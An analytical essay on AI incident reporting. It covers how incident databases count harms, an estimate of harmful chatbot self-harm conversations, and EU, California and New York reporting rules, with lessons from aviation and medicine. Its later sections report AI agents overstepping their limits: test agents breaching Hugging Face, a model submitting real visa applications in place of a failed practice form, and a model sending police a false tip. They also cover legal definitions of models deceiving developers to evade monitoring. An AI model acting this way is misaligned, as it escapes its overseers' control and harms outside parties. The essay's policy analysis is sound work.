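Even if journalists reported every harm, a total would mean little without knowing what each entry stands for. Three AIID entries about chatbots and mental health show the range:

- One concerns the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine and has nine reports attached, according to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*.
- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 975* covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors.
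- The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users each week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

Each entry adds one to the incident count. Using the figures given in the entries instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the first is a number of victims, the second a number of chatbots and the third a number of users.

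The opposite error is to count one event several times. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a new incident. The monitor also collects general articles about patterns of harm, and these articles can overlap. For example, it has one entry called *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025) and another, less than two months later, called *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth* (2026).

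In the AI Incident Database (AIID), Atherton and McGregor let editors keep one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable event within it. This helps people find the event, but anyone who adds up the records will count the event twice.

The right unit to count depends on the question. Someone estimating the burden on a health service should count victims. An engineer may prefer to count distinct faults, since one fault can harm thousands of people. A database can serve both if it separately records the number of people affected and links entries that overlap.

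### Separate estimates of harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, where researchers also have to work with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. Their method starts with a precise monitoring question in four parts, which they call SORT. They designed it to compare two periods, and their main example is about chatbots and self-harm:

| Part | Meaning | Self-harm example |
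|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and conversational AI |
| Opportunity | What creates the chance of harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | What the analyst counts as harm | The AI encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year: 2024, then 2025 |

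The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and incident databases provide a minimum for harm. In tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the analyst moves to tier 4 and gives no estimate. The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines confidence in the result.

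Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate. The directions of the rate and of exposure then determine the class:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating: investigate urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating: protect those still at risk | Receding: continue the current approach |

If the evidence doesn't establish both directions, the question is unclassifiable.

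The scheme does not classify unchanged rates clearly. In the invented example above, use tripled and the risk per conversation stayed the same. Under the basic grid, this would be classed as "mitigating", although the risk had not fallen. The more detailed version, which uses simulations, treats any trend within about 5 percent of zero as flat, so the example would be "unclassifiable" even with perfect data. A separate class for stable rates would be clearer.

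### The chatbot and self-harm case

Mengesha and colleagues first had a language model search the AIID for incidents that matched their question. It found two in 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 in 2025. Its estimate of the number of harms in those incidents rose far more, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

Six of the 12 matches from 2025 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests in which researchers elicited harmful replies. The other three were composite reports, two of which account for almost all of the increase. One assessed chatbot personas that promoted various harms, and the other was OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts. These two are probably Incidents 975 and 1253.

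Neither composite report counts the risk event in the question. A harmful persona could have had thousands of conversations or none. OpenAI's figure includes people who showed signs of distress whether or not ChatGPT responded well, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of harm.

The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite reports, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

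No source directly counted the harmful conversations, so they built a tier 2 estimate in three steps:

1. They used ChatGPT's user numbers and its share of web traffic to estimate weekly US users of all chatbots. The result rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every chatbot and every month gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
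3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they inferred that about 60 percent of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent after that. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The apparent trend depends heavily on what is counted:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
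| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID, estimated harms | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | About 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Mengesha and colleagues classified the case as "mitigating" with medium confidence because exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of 1.7. The label is easy to misread, since there were an estimated 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend always reading the label alongside the estimates.

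The simulations accounted for uncertainty by assuming that each harm estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

With these inputs, the harmful share falls in about 82 percent of simulations and rises in about 14 percent. A further rule then moves weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction isn't certain, so the 58.6 percent is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

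The simulations also vary harm and exposure independently, although the harm estimate was calculated from the exposure estimate. If the user numbers were 50% too high in both years, both estimates would be too high by the same proportion and the harmful share wouldn't change. The conclusion therefore depends much less on user numbers than on OpenAI's figures for undesirable replies.

Those figures come from OpenAI's own tests on "challenging" conversations, which may be harder than typical ones. OpenAI presented some of the figures only as graphs or relative changes, and had none for models before GPT-4o. Models can also get worse over long conversations, and some users may have chosen older models after the safer ones came out.

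Applying OpenAI's results to its competitors is a smaller problem for the direction of the trend. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use had fallen to about 60 percent by the end of 2025. Even if 60 percent of replies from every other chatbot had remained undesirable, the overall rate of undesirable replies would still have fallen from 60 percent to about 44 percent in 2025. But an average can hide worse results for some groups. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, and apps built around AI characters are popular with them, so the trend for teenagers could be different.

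### What the method needs from shared categories

The incident databases hardly affected this classification. Their minimum of 10,014 harms in 2025 was far too low to affect an estimate of 4 million. They mainly provided context, such as what harmful conversations look like and which cases to examine.

Shared categories still matter because analysts must find the same kind of event in every source. Mengesha and colleagues filtered the OECD's monitor by harm type and by the AI system's task, so they would have missed any case with the wrong labels. Even when the question is precise, classifiers can disagree about whether a reply "fails to discourage" self-harm.

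Company data also need common definitions. The study used OpenAI's definition of an undesirable reply as a proxy for its risk event. As of May 2026, Google had not published how many Gemini users had conversations showing suicidal intent. If Google published figures based on a different threshold for suicidal intent, nobody could simply add them to OpenAI's.

The method works better for self-driving cars, because US regulators define which crashes companies must report and miles driven are an obvious unit of exposure. Official records contain 537 matching crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The weight for "mitigating" was 91 percent. The 2025 mileage is still an extrapolation, based partly on Waymo's public announcements.

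For deliberate harm, it is difficult even to choose a measure of exposure. For a question about deepfake investment scams, the measure could be the number of Americans online or the number of scam attempts. The online population has been stable since 2023, so rising losses would look like growing danger per person. But scam attempts have probably risen at least as fast as successful scams, so the same losses could look like falling danger per attempt. Nobody counts the failed attempts, and Mengesha and colleagues left the question unclassified. They also left questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and wrongful arrests after face recognition errors unclassified.

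Analysts can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on a category of harm, because they may divide the incident counts by different denominators. SORT makes the choice of denominator visible, but it doesn't prevent such disagreements.

### Whether reporting bias stays stable

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel out. If a database records 5 percent of harms every year, its records double when harms double, so an analyst can measure the growth without knowing that percentage. But if the share recorded rises to 10 percent, the records double even if the number of harms stays the same.

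When few victims report, a small change in the share who do can greatly change the number of complaints. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8 percent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that was the share in 2024, a rise to 7.3 percent would explain the whole increase even if the number of victims stayed the same.

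Counts can also mislead when different organizations supply the data. In the cyberattack case, recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects noise and a different mix of contributors to Verizon's annual report.

Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's news-based counts of self-driving incidents with a better record, California's collision reports. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID had at most four self-driving incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a statistically significant correlation.

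They also used each series to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance (kappa = 0.06). The AIID phase was therefore almost no help in predicting the phase in the California data.

This casts doubt on the stable-bias assumption but doesn't refute it. There are so few AIID incidents that chance would obscure the monthly pattern even if the database always recorded the same share of collisions. The two sources also cover different events, since the AIID series includes Teslas under human supervision and some incidents outside California. A more direct test would match individual California collisions to AIID entries and calculate the share recorded each year. Most other AI harms have no mandatory record to compare with news reports.

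## How laws decide which incidents must be reported

California has its collision records because state law requires companies to file them. Similar duties for other AI systems could fill many gaps in public databases. But reports to different authorities are comparable only if the authorities require reports of the same kinds of event, which is premise (d).

These reporting duties are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (systems such as ChatGPT that people can use for many tasks) as of July 2025. California passed its law two months later, and New York and Illinois have since passed theirs.

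### Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident". An incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

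Two articles of the Act require providers to report these incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or for deciding who gets welfare benefits. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models.

California's law covers "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

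1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

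A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

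An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* explains that the final version adopts California's definition instead.

| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | The EU's four outcomes | The same four; non-binding guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches | California's four kinds of incident | Essentially the same as California |
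| Does potential harm count? | No | Not on its own | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | As in California |
| Who reports | Providers | Providers | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state agency |
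| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or infrastructure disruption | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Publication | No general duty | No general duty | Individual reports exempt from public records law; anonymised annual reports | No known duty to publish individual reports |
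| Status | Probably postponed to December 2027 or later | Enforceable since August 2026 | In force | From the start of 2027 |

The EU's list consists of outcomes, some of which can affect a single person. California's consists mostly of scenarios in which a very powerful model does something extreme. Applying the definitions to four kinds of case shows how little they overlap:

| Event | Article 73 | Article 55 | California |
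|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare system discriminates against immigrant families | Yes, once the duty applies | Only if a powerful general-purpose model was involved | No |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide | Probably not, since a general chatbot isn't normally high-risk | Probably | Probably not |
| Fraudsters use AI-generated images to take €830,000 from one victim | Probably not | Arguable: was the harm to property "serious"? | No |
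| A frontier model deceives its developer in normal use, but harms nobody | No | No | Yes, if this materially increases catastrophic risk |

None of the cases clearly must be reported in both the EU and California, so comparing the number of reports each received would reveal more about the two laws than about AI in the two places.

The laws and the taxonomies also use the same words differently. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider must report a mistaken medical analysis by an AI system even if the patient is harmed only after a doctor acts on it, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). The Commission calls this link indirect, but CSET's framework could call it direct because a clear chain of events connects the analysis to the harm. A researcher who compared "direct" cases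 across the two sets of records would be comparing different things.

### The postponed duty for high-risk systems

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025 and accepted comments until 7 November. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) lists the four aims of the reporting duty as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published it by early December.

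By then the deadline had become less urgent, because a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU governments gave the package final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect in July.

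The reporting duty in Article 73 has probably moved to the later dates too, though this is less certain. The article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to see whom it could bind before the rules for those systems apply. But it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, so someone could argue that it took effect in August 2026 as originally planned. If the duty has moved, Article 73 would not require anyone to report a repeat of the Dutch benefits scandal until December 2027 at the earliest.

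Even then, Article 73 reports will not cover all serious harm from high-risk systems. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, as critical infrastructure does, the draft guidance limits Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights. Companies would report everything else under the sector's own rules. A report that an AI system shut down part of a power grid would therefore go into different records from a report of discrimination by the same system.

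### The template for general-purpose models

The omnibus did not stop enforcement of the duty for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission had already published a separate reporting template for general-purpose models.

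act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items a provider must report, as far as it knows them. The first seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the provider has done or plans to do;
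7. what the provider recommends that the authorities do.

The other two can follow later. One is a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The other covers related patterns the provider has noticed while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. A near miss can therefore be recorded as background to a serious incident, but it doesn't trigger a report by itself.

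A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. Providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission says reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Most of the nine items are answered with a description, so two providers could report similar harms accurately without using a common label. California's form is even less structured. It covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with the company's internal use of the model, but it does not require a harm type, a cause or the number of victims. If the EU and California both received a report on the same event, an analyst would still have to classify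 it from the written descriptions.

The forms also differ in when they ask about causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that the Commission initially asks only what went wrong and what probably caused it, and leaves firm conclusions to the final report. The OECD's form has detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's approach seems better suited to a two-day deadline, since a company that must choose a category before investigating will often guess. But the database must then record which answers are provisional. According to act legal, the template has no clear field that identifies a report as initial, intermediate or final.

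### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an internal security evaluation breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This is unsurprising given the definition, since no deaths or injuries were reported and no public account suggests damage near $1 billion. The category for deceptive models doesn't require harm, but it does require that the model deceive its developer and that catastrophic risk materially increase. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that none of the year's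 similar incidents has clearly met California's definition.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). By late November, the Commission had asked for more details, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

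OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that it had a duty to notify, so it doesn't show that EU law covers such incidents while California's doesn't. Fischer and Presta say the breach arguably falls outside the Act's definition, because it led to none of the four outcomes. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the breach was reportable, though they think future incidents may not be. Constantin also cites lawyers who say that the Act's exemption for research excludes testing from its scope.

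A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a second security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke the story, says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported. A count of formal reports under Article 55 could therefore include one of OpenAI's two incidents and omit the other, even though the same law applies to both.

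### Would a shared taxonomy have changed the outcome?

If OpenAI, California and the AI Office had all used CSET's framework, they could easily have agreed that the breach was an AI harm. Hugging Face is an identifiable entity, the intrusion affected its property, and the agents' behaviour caused it. They might also have agreed that nobody was physically hurt. California's answer on reporting would still have been the same, because the test under SB 53 is whether an event is one of four extreme kinds, not whether it is an AI harm.

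The laws differ because they have different purposes. California's legislators wanted warning of severe risks from the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies. The EU's definition also protects individual rights, so one unlawful decision about a person's benefits can count as an incident. Two authorities can therefore agree about what happened and still have good reasons to want different reports.

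A shared taxonomy could have helped more in Brussels, where the dispute is partly about the word "serious". With an agreed severity scale and worked examples, OpenAI could have determined whether a breach without injuries counted as serious. But CSET's framework leaves out severity, and reviewers in the MIT pilot reached only fair agreement on severity, so legislators could not borrow a reliable threshold from researchers.

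New York copied California's definition, so the two states' reports should be easier to compare. They will also have the same gaps, so zero reported incidents in both states would not mean that agents had stopped breaking into other companies' systems.

### Federal steps in the United States

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one. None of the applications were processed, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, as Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

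The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

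These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If outsiders manipulate the agent into misbehaving, that isn't a control incident, though it may still be a cybersecurity incident.

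The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify as a control incident, assuming OpenAI had not instructed the agents to leave the test. A different category can therefore change which events companies report, but only if lawmakers require companies to report events in that category. For now, the three agencies' practices are voluntary, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such events.

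The federal bodies' records may not be comparable either. The task force is interested in a broad range of incidents, including hacks and jailbreaks (where users get a model to ignore its restrictions). The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes cases where an adversary directed the agent. If each body published a total, the task force's would probably be higher, even if both knew of every incident.

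California may let developers comply with its law by following a federal reporting standard that is equivalent to its own or stricter, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Companies could then file one report instead of two. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving this data.

A reporting deadline also helps only after someone notices the incident. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, and a duty to report within 15 days or 72 hours of discovering an incident would not have applied until then.

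### The case for wider reporting

In January 2025, well before these incidents, Dixon and Frase of CSET proposed standard contents for mandatory reports, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Reports would also state whether the harm can be remedied, how often it occurs, and whether the people affected had a choice about being exposed to the system. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents, however minor.

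Mandatory reports would be one part of a hybrid system, alongside voluntary reports and reports from citizens. Citizen reports matter because companies don't detect everything. Someone whose benefits are wrongly stopped, for example, may notice long before the software's provider does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

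GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to argue for broader reporting duties. It recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent's actions to the company responsible. To encourage early and candid reports, it suggests trying "safe harbours", which would give some legal protection to companies that report incidents.

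Several of these proposals address more than what a report contains. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Better categories would not fix this, because an authority could receive a correctly classified report and still leave other developers exposed to the same fault.

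Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law on different grounds. They argue that a threshold based on computing power misses risks that depend on an agent's autonomy, tools and setting, and they would consider those instead. They also argue that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download can't see what happens when a hospital or a bank builds an agent on it, so only companies further along the chain and their users can report those incidents.

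Matias and Zhang explicitly support shared categories. They say that transparency efforts will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and requiring better documentation of conflicts of interest.

California's own aims are another reason to widen its reporting trigger. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and say the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach was one of the most informative events of the year, but the law did not require a report on it. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI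 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The case for narrow triggers

A narrow trigger helps companies know in advance what they must report, which is especially important when mistakes are expensive. A company that fails to report under Article 73 could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the law is vague, companies' totals would reflect their attitudes to risk, because cautious companies would report trivial events to protect themselves while others would interpret the law in their own favor and report almost nothing.

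Reporting also takes work. Latham & Watkins calls the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems extensive and warns companies to keep their documentation current, because they will have little time to fill in the template. Unlike a large developer, which can assign a team to reporting, a small company might have to take engineers away from fixing the fault.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that wider reporting duties could burden authorities as well as companies, particularly if staff must review each report by hand. An estimated 4 million harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm took place in the US in 2025. If companies had to report each one separately, authorities would receive about 11,000 reports a day on this subject alone and could easily miss an urgent one.

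These are good reasons not to demand a separate report on every minor harm, but they don't justify California's present threshold. Legal certainty requires a clear trigger, but a broad trigger can be clear. California's duty to report every collision during self-driving tests is broad, and a company will almost always know whether its car hit something. SB 53's fourth category is narrow, but applying it requires a difficult judgement about whether deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk.

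The argument from capacity is also weaker for the largest developers, because only a few companies train frontier models. Reports of agents breaching outside systems would probably be few enough for staff to read, at least for now. Authorities could ask for individual reports on these events and periodic totals for common, less severe ones. The EU's code already lets providers group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

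Hoefer also thinks companies are less candid because they fear their reports will be used against them in court, and more staff and clearer rules would not remove that fear. Confidentiality can help, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law. But confidentiality also stops independent researchers from checking how companies described an incident or reclassifying it under another taxonomy.

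### Have regulators compared incidents this way?

No regulator is known to have used a shared harm taxonomy to compare AI incidents across companies or countries. The closest known example is from November 2026, when the AI Office presented a review of AI developments, including incidents, to its advisory forum. Uuk doesn't mention a taxonomy when describing the meeting.

California must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. If no incident met the threshold in 2026, the first report may have little to describe. Anonymity will make the reports harder to combine with other data, because researchers may be unable to tell whether an entry describes an event already in the AIID.

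## What shared categories have done in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Without such comparisons, nobody can yet use AI incidents to test premise (e), that comparison leads to learning. The best available evidence comes from airlines, hospitals and security teams, which have been classifying incidents for decades.

The effect of shared categories on safety is hard to isolate because fields seldom adopt them without other safety measures. Aviation also has laws that require reports, confidentiality for pilots who admit mistakes, and independent accident investigators. Any of these could explain why flying became safer.

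### Aviation's common occurrence categories

In 1999 the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team and ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, set up a joint team to agree on terms for aviation safety events. According to the article *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the lack of standard terms was limiting analysis and data sharing, and existing taxonomies often had no categories for hazards from new technology.

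The team's main product is a list of occurrence categories. An "occurrence" is an accident or an incident. Each category has a unique name and code, a definition, and notes on how to use it, according to the introduction reproduced in IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories*. An occurrence can have several categories. For example, if an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, an analyst records both events.

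The CICTT usage notes settle doubtful cases. Under these notes, if a drone loses its data link and leaves its intended path, analysts should record a loss of control, unless a faulty component broke the link, in which case they should record only the component failure. Someone could defend the opposite rule, but analysts who follow this one will at least count such events in the same way.

ICAO's member states must send it data on accidents and serious incidents involving larger aircraft. A review group then checks the classification of occurrences involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. According to ICAO, the group includes officials from about 17 states and agencies, along with manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus. AI incident databases have no comparable review group. CSET's annotators reviewed each other's work, but no outside body checks whether the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor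 classify the same event alike.

National investigators can still adapt the scheme. Australia's transport investigator, the ATSB, broadly follows ICAO's structure but includes only categories for events that are reported often or are rare but important. The ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* explains that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves the quality of the data. Some aviation data was also first recorded outside the common scheme. An ICAO paper describes how officials had to map regional records of aircraft deviating from their assigned height or position onto the common categories before they could study the risk of mid-air collisions in the Asia-Pacific region.

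Common categories make some work possible, such as counting runway accidents in several countries without rereading every report. But no known study has measured whether the categories themselves prevented accidents. Commercial flying has become much safer since 1999, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and pilot training have improved too.

### Whether analysts agree about human error

Occurrence categories describe what happened, while the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) classifies the human causes. Its 19 categories, such as "decision error" and "inadequate supervision", are grouped into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. In 2005 all branches of the US military agreed to use an expanded version of HFACS for accidents in the air, on the ground and at sea.

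*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) reports one of the largest tests of the system's reliability, in which 125 coders classified 95 causes taken from real accident reports in several industries. Agreement between coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79 for the four levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. A score of 0.67 is just high enough for tentative conclusions about the categories overall, but nine individual categories scored lower, with "decision error" the lowest at 0.46.

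When coders classified the cause described in one statement, 36 percent chose "failed to correct a known problem", 34 percent chose "inadequate supervision" and 14 percent chose a communication problem. These categories suggest different remedies, since a manager who ignores a known fault needs a different response from one who never learned of it.

The test was also fairly easy. The coders had just finished a two-day workshop, and the sample contained exactly five causes for each category (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). Most importantly, somebody had already extracted the causes, so the coders did not have to work out what had caused an accident.

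Classifying an accident's causes is harder for people who must also find them. In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) studied 123 US naval aviators training as safety officers. Each read about one of two real accidents and identified its causes using the military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes. The aviators had received 25 hours of training in human factors and aerospace medicine, including two hours of practice with the system.

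The aviators mostly agreed on which codes did not apply, but they agreed much less on the causes. At least half of them chose the same code in only 17 instances across the two accidents, and none of these reached O'Connor's threshold for acceptable agreement.

That threshold was strict. For a yes-or-no choice, his measure is approximately 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who choose the code. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they split evenly. About 89 percent had to make the same choice to reach the required 0.6. One code for inadequate oversight narrowly missed the threshold because only 87.7 percent made the same choice.

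Two experts identified 47 causes across the two accidents. The aviators' answers agreed with the experts' significantly more often than chance for only 15 of these causes, and significantly less often than chance for 17. The experts could have been wrong about some causes, but a safety officer who followed the aviators' answers would probably have overlooked several problems that the experts considered important.

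Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, wrote that the Air Force had stopped using such codes for less serious ground accidents in October 2015 because they were unreliable. He also objected to a review that had counted O'Connor's studies as evidence that HFACS was reliable. He argued that the overall scores in those studies were acceptable only because people had agreed in rejecting codes that obviously didn't apply.

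Scott Shappell, who helped to create HFACS and co-wrote the review, replied that the military had added the 147 codes. He thought it should have cut them rather than abandon the framework. His reply is consistent with Ergai's results, although he was one of her advisers. The system has worked well outside aviation too. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues had three trained analysts classify 1,137 disruptions in a trauma centre, and kappa was 0.68.

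Burnham and Shappell can both be right, because broad categories were fairly reliable and detailed codes were not. This is a reason to be careful with AI incident schemes as detailed as AIAAIC's, which has 69 specific harms. Like the naval aviators, annotators of AI incidents also have to find the causes before classifying them, but they usually work from news articles rather than detailed accident summaries.

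### Common categories for patient safety

Medicine has had several attempts at a common language, including the World Health Organization's conceptual framework for its International Classification for Patient Safety, published in 2009. The framework defines key terms and groups information into ten classes, including the type of incident, the outcome for the patient, contributing factors and actions to reduce risk. Like CSET's framework, it gives a general structure that others can turn into detailed taxonomies. Hospitals have to use it only if their own authorities require it.

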